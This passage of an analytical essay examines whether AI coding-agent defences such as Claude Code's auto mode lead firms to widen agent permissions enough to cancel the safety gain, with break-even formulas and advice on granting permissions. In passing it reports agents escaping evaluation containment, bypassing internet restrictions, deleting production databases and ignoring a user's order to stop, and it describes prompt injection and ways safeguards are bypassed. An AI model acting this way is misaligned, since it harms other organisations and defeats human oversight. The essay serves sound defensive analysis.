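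Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he told Vorwerck. Nuro's security and legal staff had considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. This is close to a direct report of risk compensation, because the firm accepted a level of exposure it had previously refused once it had a new safeguard. Most of the extra work was on tasks where the agent can use a numerical score to check whether it is improving, which makes some failures easier to spot.

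Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through its central settings. Its agents connect to customer records, support tickets and the data warehouse. The company had rolled out Claude Code in February, a month before the auto mode preview, so auto mode can't explain the rollout. But auto mode removed the need for hand-written lists of approved commands, which had restricted what the agents could do.

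All three firms kept some limits. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Gusto, an engineer leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. The company also routes connector traffic through a proxy that restricts what agents can do. These limits apply where a mistake would be hardest to undo or would affect someone else, so the firms seem to have understood that the classifier didn't cover everything equally well.

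But some of these limits depend on one person remembering to switch modes. Amazon's Kiro agent deleted a production environment when a limit was missing.

### Cutting access when risk looks higher

If people widen access when risk seems lower, we would expect them to narrow it when risk seems higher. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged that the model could do too much damage. It did so before a release, not in response to harm the model had done to customers. Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary and expects to release models of similar capability more broadly as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards mature, but it set no date or test for this.

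The restrictions after the summer's incidents responded to actual failures. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SC Media notes that the evaluation used reduced safeguards and did not represent a typical business deployment. OpenAI moved staff to security work and delayed research. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, training in which a model learns from scored attempts, was still on hold on 26 August. It restarted two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

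Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

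In September, OpenAI paused again after an agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run. The pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so this pause was also conditional, with no end date.

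Companies seem to tighten restrictions faster than they loosen them, but the tightening doesn't last as long. The companies stopped work within weeks of an incident, whereas auto mode took almost five months to go from preview to default on its first plans. The August holds lasted only weeks, but auto mode was still Claude Code's starting mode in Anthropic's documentation in late 2026. Swedish drivers' extra caution after the 1967 switch to driving on the right was also brief, lasting about six weeks. The comparison is limited because OpenAI tied its later pause to new safeguards, while the drivers just got used to the road.

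The restrictions also applied mainly to the laboratories' own training and testing, and customers' defaults kept loosening in the same weeks. Anthropic first made auto mode the default on some plans 15 days after disclosing the breaches, and OpenAI retired the extra Codex prompts while its largest run was on hold.

That could be consistent, because the evaluations had weaker safeguards than the released products, and their failures are a poor guide to how a coding agent behaves on an ordinary project. Still, an employer who took the pauses to mean that suppliers had become more cautious everywhere would have been wrong about the software on its own staff's computers.

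## Calculating whether total risk rose or fell

Few firms have enough teams to run a trial measuring how much a new defence leads staff to loosen permissions. But a firm can calculate how much exposure would have to grow to cancel the defence's benefit, then judge whether its agents' exposure has grown by close to that much. For this it needs to estimate what share of the old risk the defence doesn't affect and how much it reduces the rest.

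### How far exposure can grow

Let $s$ be the share of the firm's original risk in the rows of its coverage table where the defence does nothing, and let $f$ be the factor by which the defence cuts risk in the other rows. Set the old total risk at 1. If people go on using the agent as before, the new total is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{f}$$

If exposure then grows $g$ times in every row, total risk is $g$ times this amount. It returns to its old level when

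$$g = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/f}$$

This value of $g$ is the break-even growth. If a defence leaves 10% of the risk uncovered and cuts the rest tenfold, the covered 90% shrinks to 9%, and 19% of the old risk remains. Exposure can then grow to 5.3 times its original level before total risk returns to where it was. Eliminating all the covered risk would raise that limit only to 10 times, because the uncovered 10% would remain. The table shows the break-even growth for other defences.

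| Share uncovered | Rest of the risk halved | Cut tenfold | Cut a hundredfold | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Once a defence is fairly good, covering more kinds of harm helps more than strengthening it. If 30% of the risk is uncovered, strengthening the defence from a tenfold to a hundredfold cut in the covered risk raises the break-even from 2.7 to 3.3. Keeping the tenfold cut and halving the uncovered share raises it to 4.3.

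The formula assumes that the average failure does as much damage as before. If failures become twice as damaging, perhaps because developers now trust the agent with more important projects, the break-even point halves from 5.3 to 2.6.

It also assumes that exposure grows equally in every row. If developers only run more of the commands that the defence covers, they can run up to $f$ times as many before total risk exceeds its old level. A new connection has no earlier exposure to multiply, so the firm has to add its expected loss to the risk that remains. If 19% of the old risk remains, total risk exceeds its old level once the new connection adds more than 81% of the old total.

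### The software firm at each step

In the earlier example, a new sandbox cut the firm's expected losses from sandboxed commands from $1,000 a month to $100. Suppose that network access adds $250 a month in expected losses from leaks through approved addresses, access to staff mailboxes adds $750, and access to the production database adds $3,000. These figures are invented, and the sandbox covers none of the three additions.

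| Step | Monthly loss with the old sandbox | Share uncovered | Break-even growth | Monthly loss with the new sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Commands in a sandbox | $1,000 | 0% | 10 | $100 |
| 3. Network access | $1,250 | 20% | 3.6 | $350 |
| 4. Staff mailboxes | $2,000 | 50% | 1.8 | $1,100 |
| 5. Production database | $5,000 | 80% | 1.2 | $4,100 |

Step 1 is missing because an agent that only reads code runs no commands for a sandbox to make safer.

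With each step, the same sandbox allows a smaller increase in use before the firm's losses return to their earlier level. At step 2, its developers could run ten times as many commands without the firm losing more than before. At step 5, using the agent about a fifth more would bring losses back to where they were.

The last column shows the firm's expected losses if it stays at 1,000 commands a month but widens access because of the new sandbox. Opening the network leaves expected losses at $350, still well below the $1,000 at step 2. Opening the mailboxes raises them to $1,100, which is more than before the sandbox improved, even though the sandbox works exactly as the supplier promised.

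A firm will have only rough figures, but these are often enough. If it estimates that 20% to 40% of the risk is uncovered, a tenfold cut in the rest puts the break-even between 3.6 and 2.2 times the original activity. Under either estimate, total risk has fallen if the firm's agents do 1.5 times as much as before and risen if they do five times as much.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Claude Code's auto mode is the only agent defence with published figures that allow this calculation for real use. It replaced human reviewers with a classifier, so $f$ is the share of dangerous actions people let through divided by the share the classifier lets through. Exposure must include every action the agent attempts, checked or not, because the two miss rates already reflect how well actions were checked.

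The human miss rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour the study measured. Each tester saw a dangerous command in one permission prompt, but the command was only text, so approving it did no damage.

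Anthropic then ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. It published the totals and the two cells in which the reviewers disagreed, so the other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%, so they missed 86.4% and 11% respectively. Dividing the first miss rate by the second gives a break-even of about 7.8. If every danger resembled these commands, people who moved to auto mode could have their agents attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than before the switch. If a tenth of a firm's risk comes from harms that auto mode doesn't cover, the break-even falls to 4.7.

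Having a tester also review the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little protection, because testers caught only 6 of those 116 commands (5%). They caught 15% of the commands auto mode blocked, so the ones it allowed were probably also harder for people to spot.

The testers' block rate fell from 17% to 5% over a session, but this raises the break-even only from 7.5 to 8.6. The change is small because auto mode's rate stayed the same and the testers missed most of the commands even at the start.

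The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the human figure. Testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

People can do much better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that participants who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, though none had a professional software background. They were supervising everyday tasks such as email and purchases, which are easier to judge than shell commands. Overreach was also common, at 7 actions out of 18, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. People who rarely see a bad request stop looking for one, and real coding sessions are probably closer to Anthropic's test in that respect.

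The commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch because they were clearly dangerous. Auto mode does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant, as it did in the vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

For its other comparison, Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

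In manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. At 6.3% and 2.4%, the total number of sessions with such an action would be the same if people ran about 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode as they would have approved manually.

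That is a third of the 7.8-fold cut in the tester experiment, but both results could be right, and the published figures fit two explanations. First, each session may contain more risky actions, because Claude runs for longer between interruptions in auto mode. If each session contained three times as many, a 7.8-fold cut per action would appear as a 2.6-fold cut per session, and the 2.6 would already include much of the extra exposure. Second, auto mode may leave about 29% of serious harm untouched, which would also turn 7.8 into 2.6 under the break-even formula.

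The comparison is more realistic than the tester experiment but less trustworthy, because Anthropic did not assign people to a mode. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and users had good reason to turn it off for dangerous work. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article, does this when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, production accidents will cluster in manually approved sessions, however good the review is. The bias could also go the other way, since people who delegate the most work to agents are likely to switch to auto mode early.

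The rates are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flags sessions because auto mode blocked something in them, the auto mode group will include many harmless sessions, which will make its rate look low. If auto mode sessions are flagged 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the risk per session is the same in both modes. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

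The classifier's typical mistake is to infer consent that the user hasn't given, and the grader, also a model, had to make the same kind of judgement about whether the user had asked for the action. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will record some of auto mode's failures as things the user wanted, and the 2.4% will exclude them. It would make that mistake in manual sessions too, but the reviewer who missed the failures there doesn't share the weakness. Having people grade a random sample of the sessions without knowing the mode would show how much this affects the results.

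Anthropic also had an interest in the answer. It commissioned the tester experiment, analysed the sessions itself, and published both results in an announcement defending a change it had already decided to make. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* credits the results to internal and independent testing, but neither of these two comparisons was independent. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. The gap in the tester experiment is too wide for small flaws to explain, though the 2.6 is much easier to doubt.

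### A quarter more pull requests

Adopters of auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which is the only published sign of how much more work people hand over in it. If exposure grew in proportion, it rose to about 1.25 times its earlier level, well below either break-even point.

| Source of the break-even | Break-even growth | Total risk after a 25% rise in exposure, as a share of the old level | Offset |
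|---|---|---|---|
| Tester experiment | 7.8 | 16% | 4% |
| Flagged sessions | 2.6 | 48% | 15% |

On these figures, greater exposure offset between 4% and 15% of the safety gain. Total risk would have risen only if pull requests understate the growth in exposure by a factor of about two on the less favourable estimate, or about six on the more favourable one.

A factor of two is possible. Nuro's overnight agent worked for seven hours to produce three pull requests. At Gusto, Martin Emde has unattended jobs that compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. They produce no pull requests, but they read text that many other people wrote, where any planted instructions would be. A firm could connect its agents to every system it owns without changing its pull-request count.

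The 25% could also overstate the effect of auto mode, because the most enthusiastic users of agents probably adopted it first. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which developers merged more pull requests after adopting Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, so heavier use of agents may account for much of the difference. They also cite a finding that pull requests written with AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments and reviews than pull requests people wrote alone. If the same is true of people who adopted auto mode, more code is reaching the main project with less review of each change, and counting pull requests would not measure that loss of protection.

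Anthropic's figure that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions measures time rather than the number of actions, and the miss rates already account for the missing prompts. The figure therefore isn't evidence of backfire, even though nine is more than 7.8. Longer runs matter mainly because a mistake can spread further before anyone notices it. If that doubled the harm from an average failure, the break-even from the flagged sessions would fall from 2.6 to 1.3, barely above the 1.25-fold growth in output.

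Rare disasters are harder still to include. Suppose ordinary agent failures cost a firm $1,000 a month, and a $10 million breach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each month. The breach adds another $1,000 a month in expected losses, so half the firm's risk comes from an event that it has a 0.6% chance of seeing in five years. If a new defence stops all the ordinary failures but not the breach, $s$ is 50%, and exposure can at most double without raising total risk. But the defence would appear from the firm's incident log to cover everything. The same problem affects Anthropic's comparisons, because neither was designed to measure how often such events happen.

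### Choosing the baseline

These break-evens all depend on what people did before auto mode. Anthropic's baseline was manual approval as most people practise it, which is fair for the average user, but some users had turned the checks off and others read every prompt. The table repeats the calculation for each group, using auto mode's 11% miss rate from the tester experiment and its 17% miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach.

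| What auto mode replaces | Dangerous actions missed before | Break-even if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed checks | 100% | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Habitual clicking, as in the tester experiment | 86.4% | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Non-developers approving each everyday action | 40.3% | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Careful review (invented figure) | 5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The table mixes results from different tests, so its figures are only a guide to size.

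People who had turned off the checks gain most from auto mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. The 100% figure slightly overstates their risk, because Anthropic's documentation lists a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, that Claude Code won't approve by itself even in bypass mode. The documentation also recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a failure does less damage. People who follow that advice gain less from auto mode than people who skip the checks on an ordinary laptop.

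Independent evidence for this group is less encouraging. In the tests for *Shall We Approve?*, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, a break-even of only 1.3. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%, a break-even of only 1.1. The paper promotes a rival system and tested auto mode with another company's models, so these figures probably understate the protection customers get. They still show that the break-even depends heavily on the kind of danger. A classifier that reads only the command has little chance of noticing that a project's own migration script also drops three tables.

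Most manual reviewers seem to click out of habit at least some of the time, including many of the careful code reviewers Wu and colleagues surveyed.

For someone who reads every prompt properly, the break-even is below 1, so total risk rises as soon as they switch to auto mode, even if the agent does nothing more than before. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for this group. The 52 cases behind the classifier's 17% miss rate support this. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person may already have denied some of the actions the classifier let through.

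The same developer can belong to different groups on the same day. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners adjusted their scrutiny based on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, time pressure and the action's possible consequences. A firm should therefore choose a baseline for each kind of action instead of for each person.

The difference is large when careful review is concentrated where failures do the most harm. Suppose a firm has 100 developers whose agents attempt equally many dangerous actions. Before auto mode, 25 of them bypass the checks, 60 click through prompts as Anthropic's testers did, and 15 review carefully and miss 5%. Together they let through 78% of dangerous actions. Auto mode misses 11%, so the firm's break-even is 78/11, or about 7.

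Now suppose that the 15 careful developers look after production systems, where a failure does fifty times as much damage. The break-even for the whole firm falls to about 1.2, because switching to auto mode more than doubles the risk on that work. If those 15 keep reviewing by hand and only the other 85 switch, the break-even is about 2.4. An average over all the staff, or over all of Anthropic's users, would not show this difference.

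### When more risk is worth accepting

A rise in total risk does not by itself show that a firm chose badly. Kunsman, who works on Gusto's cloud systems, weighs the time he saves against what the agent could get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. At the break-even growth, risk returns to its old level, but the best level of use may be higher or lower.

Suppose the software firm has installed its new sandbox, given the agent network access, and is now deciding whether to give the agent access to staff mailboxes, which would add $750 a month in expected losses. Mailbox access is worth granting if it would save $1,500 of staff time a month, even though it would push total risk above its level before the new sandbox, but not if it would save only $500.

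But the firm does not base its decision on those totals if its customers bear part of the loss. Suppose customers whose invoices and contracts leak bear $600 of the $750 and the firm pays the remaining $150.

| Staff time saved each month | Firm's gain | Customers' loss | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,350 | $600 | gain of $750 |
| $500 | $350 | $600 | loss of $250 |

The firm opens the mailboxes in both cases. When it saves $500, it profits by imposing a larger loss on customers who had no say. When it saves $1,500, it could compensate the customers and still come out ahead, but unless someone compensates them, they are still $600 a month worse off. The objection that extra risk pays for itself is therefore strongest when the people taking the risk would also bear the losses.

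*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the firm's side of this more generally. To maximise its profit, each company chooses how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking them, and it counts harm to others only as far as it expects to be held liable. Deploying more agents gives a company more reason to check them, because it has more to lose. Better-aligned agents give it less reason, because they do less damage unchecked. The paper concludes, from theory rather than measurement, that companies with little liability will deploy too many agents and check them too little. In the model, liability determines whether a company's view of which risks are worth taking matches everyone else's.

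An agent can harm people other than its user, including colleagues in the same firm. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster. That job could have belonged to a colleague, who would have lost the work while the user lost nothing. Auto mode's default rules block changes to shared jobs that the agent didn't create, and the customers Vorwerck describes keep messages to other people out of auto mode. Both practices suggest that suppliers and employers notice some of these harms without being sued.

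People who deploy agents are more likely to notice harm to a colleague than harm to a stranger whose details were in someone's mailbox. Insurers could put a price on harm to strangers, and a firm's premium would then rise when it widened its agents' access. However, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), methods for pricing agent failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage. For now, a firm that wants to include its customers' losses in the calculation has to estimate them itself.

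## Setting permissions that stay within what the defence covers

A firm can use a break-even figure to work out how much extra exposure it can accept, but staff may still add that exposure where the defence does nothing. To prevent this, the firm has to control the order in which permissions change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, recommends several of the steps below. It gives no test results, so the sequence is mostly inferred from the evidence on drivers and agent users.

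### Install the defence and change nothing else

The firm should first install the defence without changing any permissions. If it loosens permissions at the same time, the extra actions will push its incident count up while any fall in failures per action pushes it down, and it won't be able to tell whether the defence works. It should also set the agents' starting permission mode centrally, because otherwise a supplier's new default can change permissions without anyone at the firm deciding to.

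Waiting for incidents is a slow way to measure whether a new defence works. If the agent used to cause an average of one failure a month, 37% of months would pass without a failure even if the defence did nothing. The firm would need three months in a row without a failure before luck became an unlikely explanation. Staff can get results sooner by hiding harmless fake attacks in files the agent reads and asking it for things it should refuse. If 60 varied attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks like those is probably below 5%. OpenAI also advises checking that staff can stop the agent and revoke its access.

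During the freeze, the firm loses the work its agents would have done with wider permissions. Planted tests shorten the freeze, but they cover only the attacks that staff thought of.

### Widen one kind of access at a time

Anyone requesting wider access for an agent should name the harm that access could increase and the defence that covers that harm. If no defence covers it, the firm should find one or openly accept the added risk.

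Permissions also interact, as Willison's warning about combined access implies, so the firm has to check each new one against the others. Five permissions make ten pairs to check, and a sixth adds five more. A firm that gives an agent access to three accounts in one week and then has a leak will struggle to work out which access to revoke.

A grant should start with the narrowest useful access, such as read-only access to one folder. Anthropic advises a trial run on fake data for connectors that someone else hosts.

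If the firm has enough teams, half of them can get access later and serve as a comparison group. With eight teams, the firm could not measure a modest change, but it might notice that the teams with new access had started connecting other accounts. The main drawback of this step is delay, since five grants at six weeks each take about seven months.

### Cap what nobody can undo

Actions that the firm can't reverse, or that affect people outside it, need limits however well the defence scores. A benchmark estimates how often attacks of a certain kind succeed, but it is little help in judging a rare failure whose harm could outweigh years of saved staff time.

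OpenAI suggests asking how serious a result an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide. A spending limit alone doesn't answer this. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

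Removing an agent's ability to do something works better than asking the user to approve it each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they applied to. Under the "ask" rules, participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, including 17 of 23 requests to read their private messages. The difference is large, though some of it may be because people wrote "never" where they cared most.

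A cap is less convenient because a person has to finish the job, but the number of these jobs can be small. At the rate in Anthropic's usage data, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would leave a person about 16 jobs to finish.

### Let grants expire, and decide beforehand what ends them

OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones. An expiry date means someone has to review a connector that may have changed since it was approved. But people can click through renewals as they do permission prompts, so unused grants should lapse automatically, and renewals should go to someone who can see what the agent did with the access. The credential has to expire along with the setting. Stopping an agent does not cancel a token that another service already holds, and work already under way can continue even after the token is cancelled.

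The firm should also write down in advance which findings will lead it to revoke a permission, because teams that have come to depend on the access have a reason to explain incidents away. One IBM developer interviewed by Lee and colleagues had set such a limit for an agent that manages computer systems, reasoning that below 80% performance the agent was "actively harming your system rather than helping".

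Actual harm and successful planted attacks are better triggers for withdrawing an agent's access than blocked actions, which include false alarms. At auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent taking 2,000 harmless actions a day would have eight blocked. Even with the better triggers, the firm will sometimes withdraw access because of bad luck, and a team will have to rebuild its work without it.

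### Existing controls that resist compensation

**Suspended allow-rules.** Anthropic says that auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, namely those that grant blanket shell access, open-ended use of interpreters such as Python, or use of package managers' commands for running scripts. Otherwise, the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier. The suspension therefore prevents permissions that people loosened before they had the defence from weakening it. However, Anthropic describes its list of these rules as a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete, and the rules return as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic's usage data show that such rules are common, but its posts don't measure how many harmful commands the suspension stops.

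**Denials that no approval can override.** Claude Code has several kinds of denial, and they differ in what can get round them.

| Kind of denial | What can get round it |
|---|---|
| Soft block in auto mode's classifier | A developer's own exception, even if the company set the block |
| Hard block in the classifier | Leaving auto mode, running the command by hand, or a mistake by the classifier |
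| Deny rule in settings the company manages | No approval, exception or mode, though a rule about a command's text may miss the same program in another form |

Anthropic says that deny rules apply even in bypass mode, so they still protect a firm whose staff have switched off the other checks. Any developer can undo a soft block, so a company that writes its policy only as soft blocks might wrongly believe it has set a firm limit. Anthropic warns that this arrangement is "not a hard policy boundary".

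Limits that depend on how a model interprets them are weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies* also tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending. In simulations of a "never" rule for each kind of action, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Plain instructions can fail completely. The paper describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

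**Approval for every instance.** NVIDIA's red team advises that a person approve each action that breaks the sandbox's limits, such as a new network connection, and considers one approval for many runs inadequate. That would rule out "don't ask again" for those actions. The advice is based on the team's experience, and NVIDIA gives no measurements. If such exceptions were common, the rule would add to approval fatigue. To keep them rare, NVIDIA would let the agent work freely in its own folder, approve a few specific operations in advance, and have the company ban access to critical files outright.

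Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning about combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. It limits an agent to two of the three in one session. Meta groups access to sensitive systems with private data, and the power to change things with external communication. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. The rule resists risk compensation because a better benchmark score doesn't change how many of these properties an agent has. But Meta intends the rule to last only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and it sets no score for deciding when they can, so a firm could easily decide that its new model is reliable enough.

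Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no trial of it. It also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent, which wiped a live database during a code freeze, would have complied with the rule if it had read only trusted input.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various scenarios. Participants often granted too much or too little. A model trained on their answers predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions.

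Such a system could cut permission prompts considerably, but it predicts what people would allow rather than what is safe. If users became more permissive after a new defence arrived, the system could learn to be more permissive too. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

### Telling users what a defence doesn't do

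A supplier can make users less likely to overestimate an improvement by stating its effect on each kind of harm and reporting how often persistent attackers succeed. For example, it could say that commands in the sandbox can now do less damage but connected mailboxes are no safer than before.

Anthropic's post launching auto mode warned that the classifier might let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier lacks context about the user's environment. This is more useful than the post's statement that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it, which is true of every defence and gives users little to act on, because a user can recognise a vague request and make it more precise.

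It is unclear whether stating a defence's limits changes what people permit, since none of the agent studies above varied what users knew about those limits. Research on security warnings, reviewed by Salerno and colleagues, shows that presentation affects how people respond and that the effect weakens with repetition. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who had heard of agent incidents skipped close review more often than those who had not. Users also seem to judge poorly how well they are protected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies*, participants felt highly in control under all three designs, although one blocked noticeably less overreach than the others.

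It therefore makes sense to put the statement on the screen where someone decides whether to connect a mailbox, and to back it with a limit that applies even if nobody reads the statement. The randomised trial described earlier could test the wording by giving some teams only the defence's scores and others both its scores and its limits.

### When strict limits drive people to bypass them

The main objection to strict limits is that they create friction, and people who tire of it may switch the checks off. Martin Emde, who works on AI tools at Gusto, told Vorwerck that work across several repositories used to stall while the agent waited for approval to open folders. His colleague Chad Kunsman wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk that a planted instruction would get through. For both, auto mode was looser than answering every prompt but much safer than having no checks.

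In its own analysis, Gusto found that auto mode had denied something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. This shows that the classifier was active, but not that its denials were right. Gusto is also a single customer picked by Anthropic, so its experience can't show how common the problem is.

A simple calculation shows when the looser mode is better. Let $m_s$ be the share of dangerous actions that strict review misses when people actually do it, $m_l$ the share that the looser mode misses, and $q$ the share of dangerous actions that happen while the strict checks are off. Strict review then misses $q + (1-q)\,m_s$ overall, and the looser mode lets less through when

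$$q > \frac{m_l - m_s}{1 - m_s}$$

In the tester experiment, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous actions. If careful reviewers miss 5%, an invented figure, the firm is better off with auto mode when staff bypass the checks for more than about 6% of dangerous actions. That threshold rises to about 13% if auto mode misses 17%, and to about 9% if it misses 11% but people also give the agent a quarter more to do. If the reviewers are no better than Anthropic's testers, auto mode is better even when nobody bypasses the checks.

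Strict review is safer where people actually keep the strict checks on, as Kunsman does for production work, because $q$ is then close to zero. The formula also assumes that the looser mode covers the danger in question, and auto mode's results on shell commands don't show that it does so for mail.

Friction comes mostly from approval prompts. A read-only account doesn't trigger any, so it can't cause approval fatigue, and nobody can quickly switch it off. It can still push people towards other tools if it blocks legitimate work. OpenAI recommends telling users which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

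The right balance also depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic treats too much friction for experts and too much trust for non-experts as separate failures. The software firm could give its developers auto mode and its support staff fixed, narrow access.

### Deciding on mailbox access

The software firm has installed its new sandbox, kept permissions frozen while testing it, and then opened the network to the agent. Now a manager proposes giving the agent access to staff mailboxes so that it can read and reply to customers' bug reports. The manager justifies this by saying the sandbox has made the agent safe.

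The coverage table shows that this reason fails, because the sandbox does not prevent misuse of a connected account. The firm could still give the agent access to the mailboxes if another defence protected against that misuse, so it looks for a design that includes one.

Meta works through a similar case, a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot that has all three risky properties. One of Meta's remedies is to accept mail only from trusted senders, but the firm can't use it because bug reports come from strangers. Another is to have a person approve each message before it goes out. Taking away the right to send mail would not be enough for the firm's agent, which could still send data over the network. Meta's remaining option is to keep private data out of the agent's reach.

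The firm combines the last two. Software outside the model opens a new session for each bug report and gives it only that customer's messages. The session has no shell, no network and no memory of earlier sessions, since instructions planted in an agent's memory can return each time it starts. The agent writes a draft, and an employee decides whether to send it. If an attacker writes in and takes over the session, the session can leak only the attacker's own messages.

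The table compares this with full access, using the earlier figures for the full mailbox and equally invented ones for the narrow version.

| Monthly figures | Full mailbox, agent sends | One customer at a time, employee sends |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $1,500 | $1,100 |
| Expected loss | $750 | $100 |
| Part of the loss that customers bear | $600 | $80 |
| Firm's own gain | $1,350 | $1,080 |
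| Gain for everyone together | $750 | $1,000 |

If the firm counted only its own losses, it would choose full mailbox access. Compared with the narrow version, that choice saves another $400 and adds $650 in expected losses, of which customers would bear $520. The cap on actions that affect outsiders is meant to prevent choices like this.

It also protects the firm from errors in its own estimates. If the expected loss from full access were $500 instead of $750, the two options would be equally good for everyone combined. One encouraging benchmark could persuade a manager to cut the estimate by a third, and the firm's figures are far from accurate to within a third.

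The firm therefore refuses to let the agent send mail and grants the narrow version to half its support teams for 60 days. It will withdraw the grant if any of these things happens:

- a message goes out that no employee sent;
- a planted test message gets another customer's details into a draft;
- employees send more than one in ten of the faulty drafts that the firm deliberately mixes in;
- the mail connector gains a new action that nobody has reviewed.

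The third condition may be hard to meet. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although a reply to a customer is easier to judge than a shell command. If employees fail, the firm can first try giving each of them fewer drafts to check.

This grant doesn't change if the supplier releases a better sandbox during the 60 days, because the sandbox wasn't a reason for it.

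### Signs that permissions have outrun the defence

The firm should watch for the same mistake elsewhere. These signs suggest that permissions have grown beyond what its defences cover:

- Written reasons for new access mention a defence that does nothing for that kind of access, as when a team connects its calendar "because the agent is sandboxed".
- Exposure is rising fastest in the parts of the coverage table marked "none" or "untested".
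- Staff defend wider access by pointing to a lack of incidents, although the agent has had the access too briefly for an incident to be likely.
- Exceptions have become routine, so that people approve the same one every day.
- Employees catch fewer of the planted errors than they did when the grant began.
- Total exposure is close to the break-even growth for that defence, or nobody has estimated it.
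- Nobody can name the person responsible for a connected account, or explain how to cut it off today.
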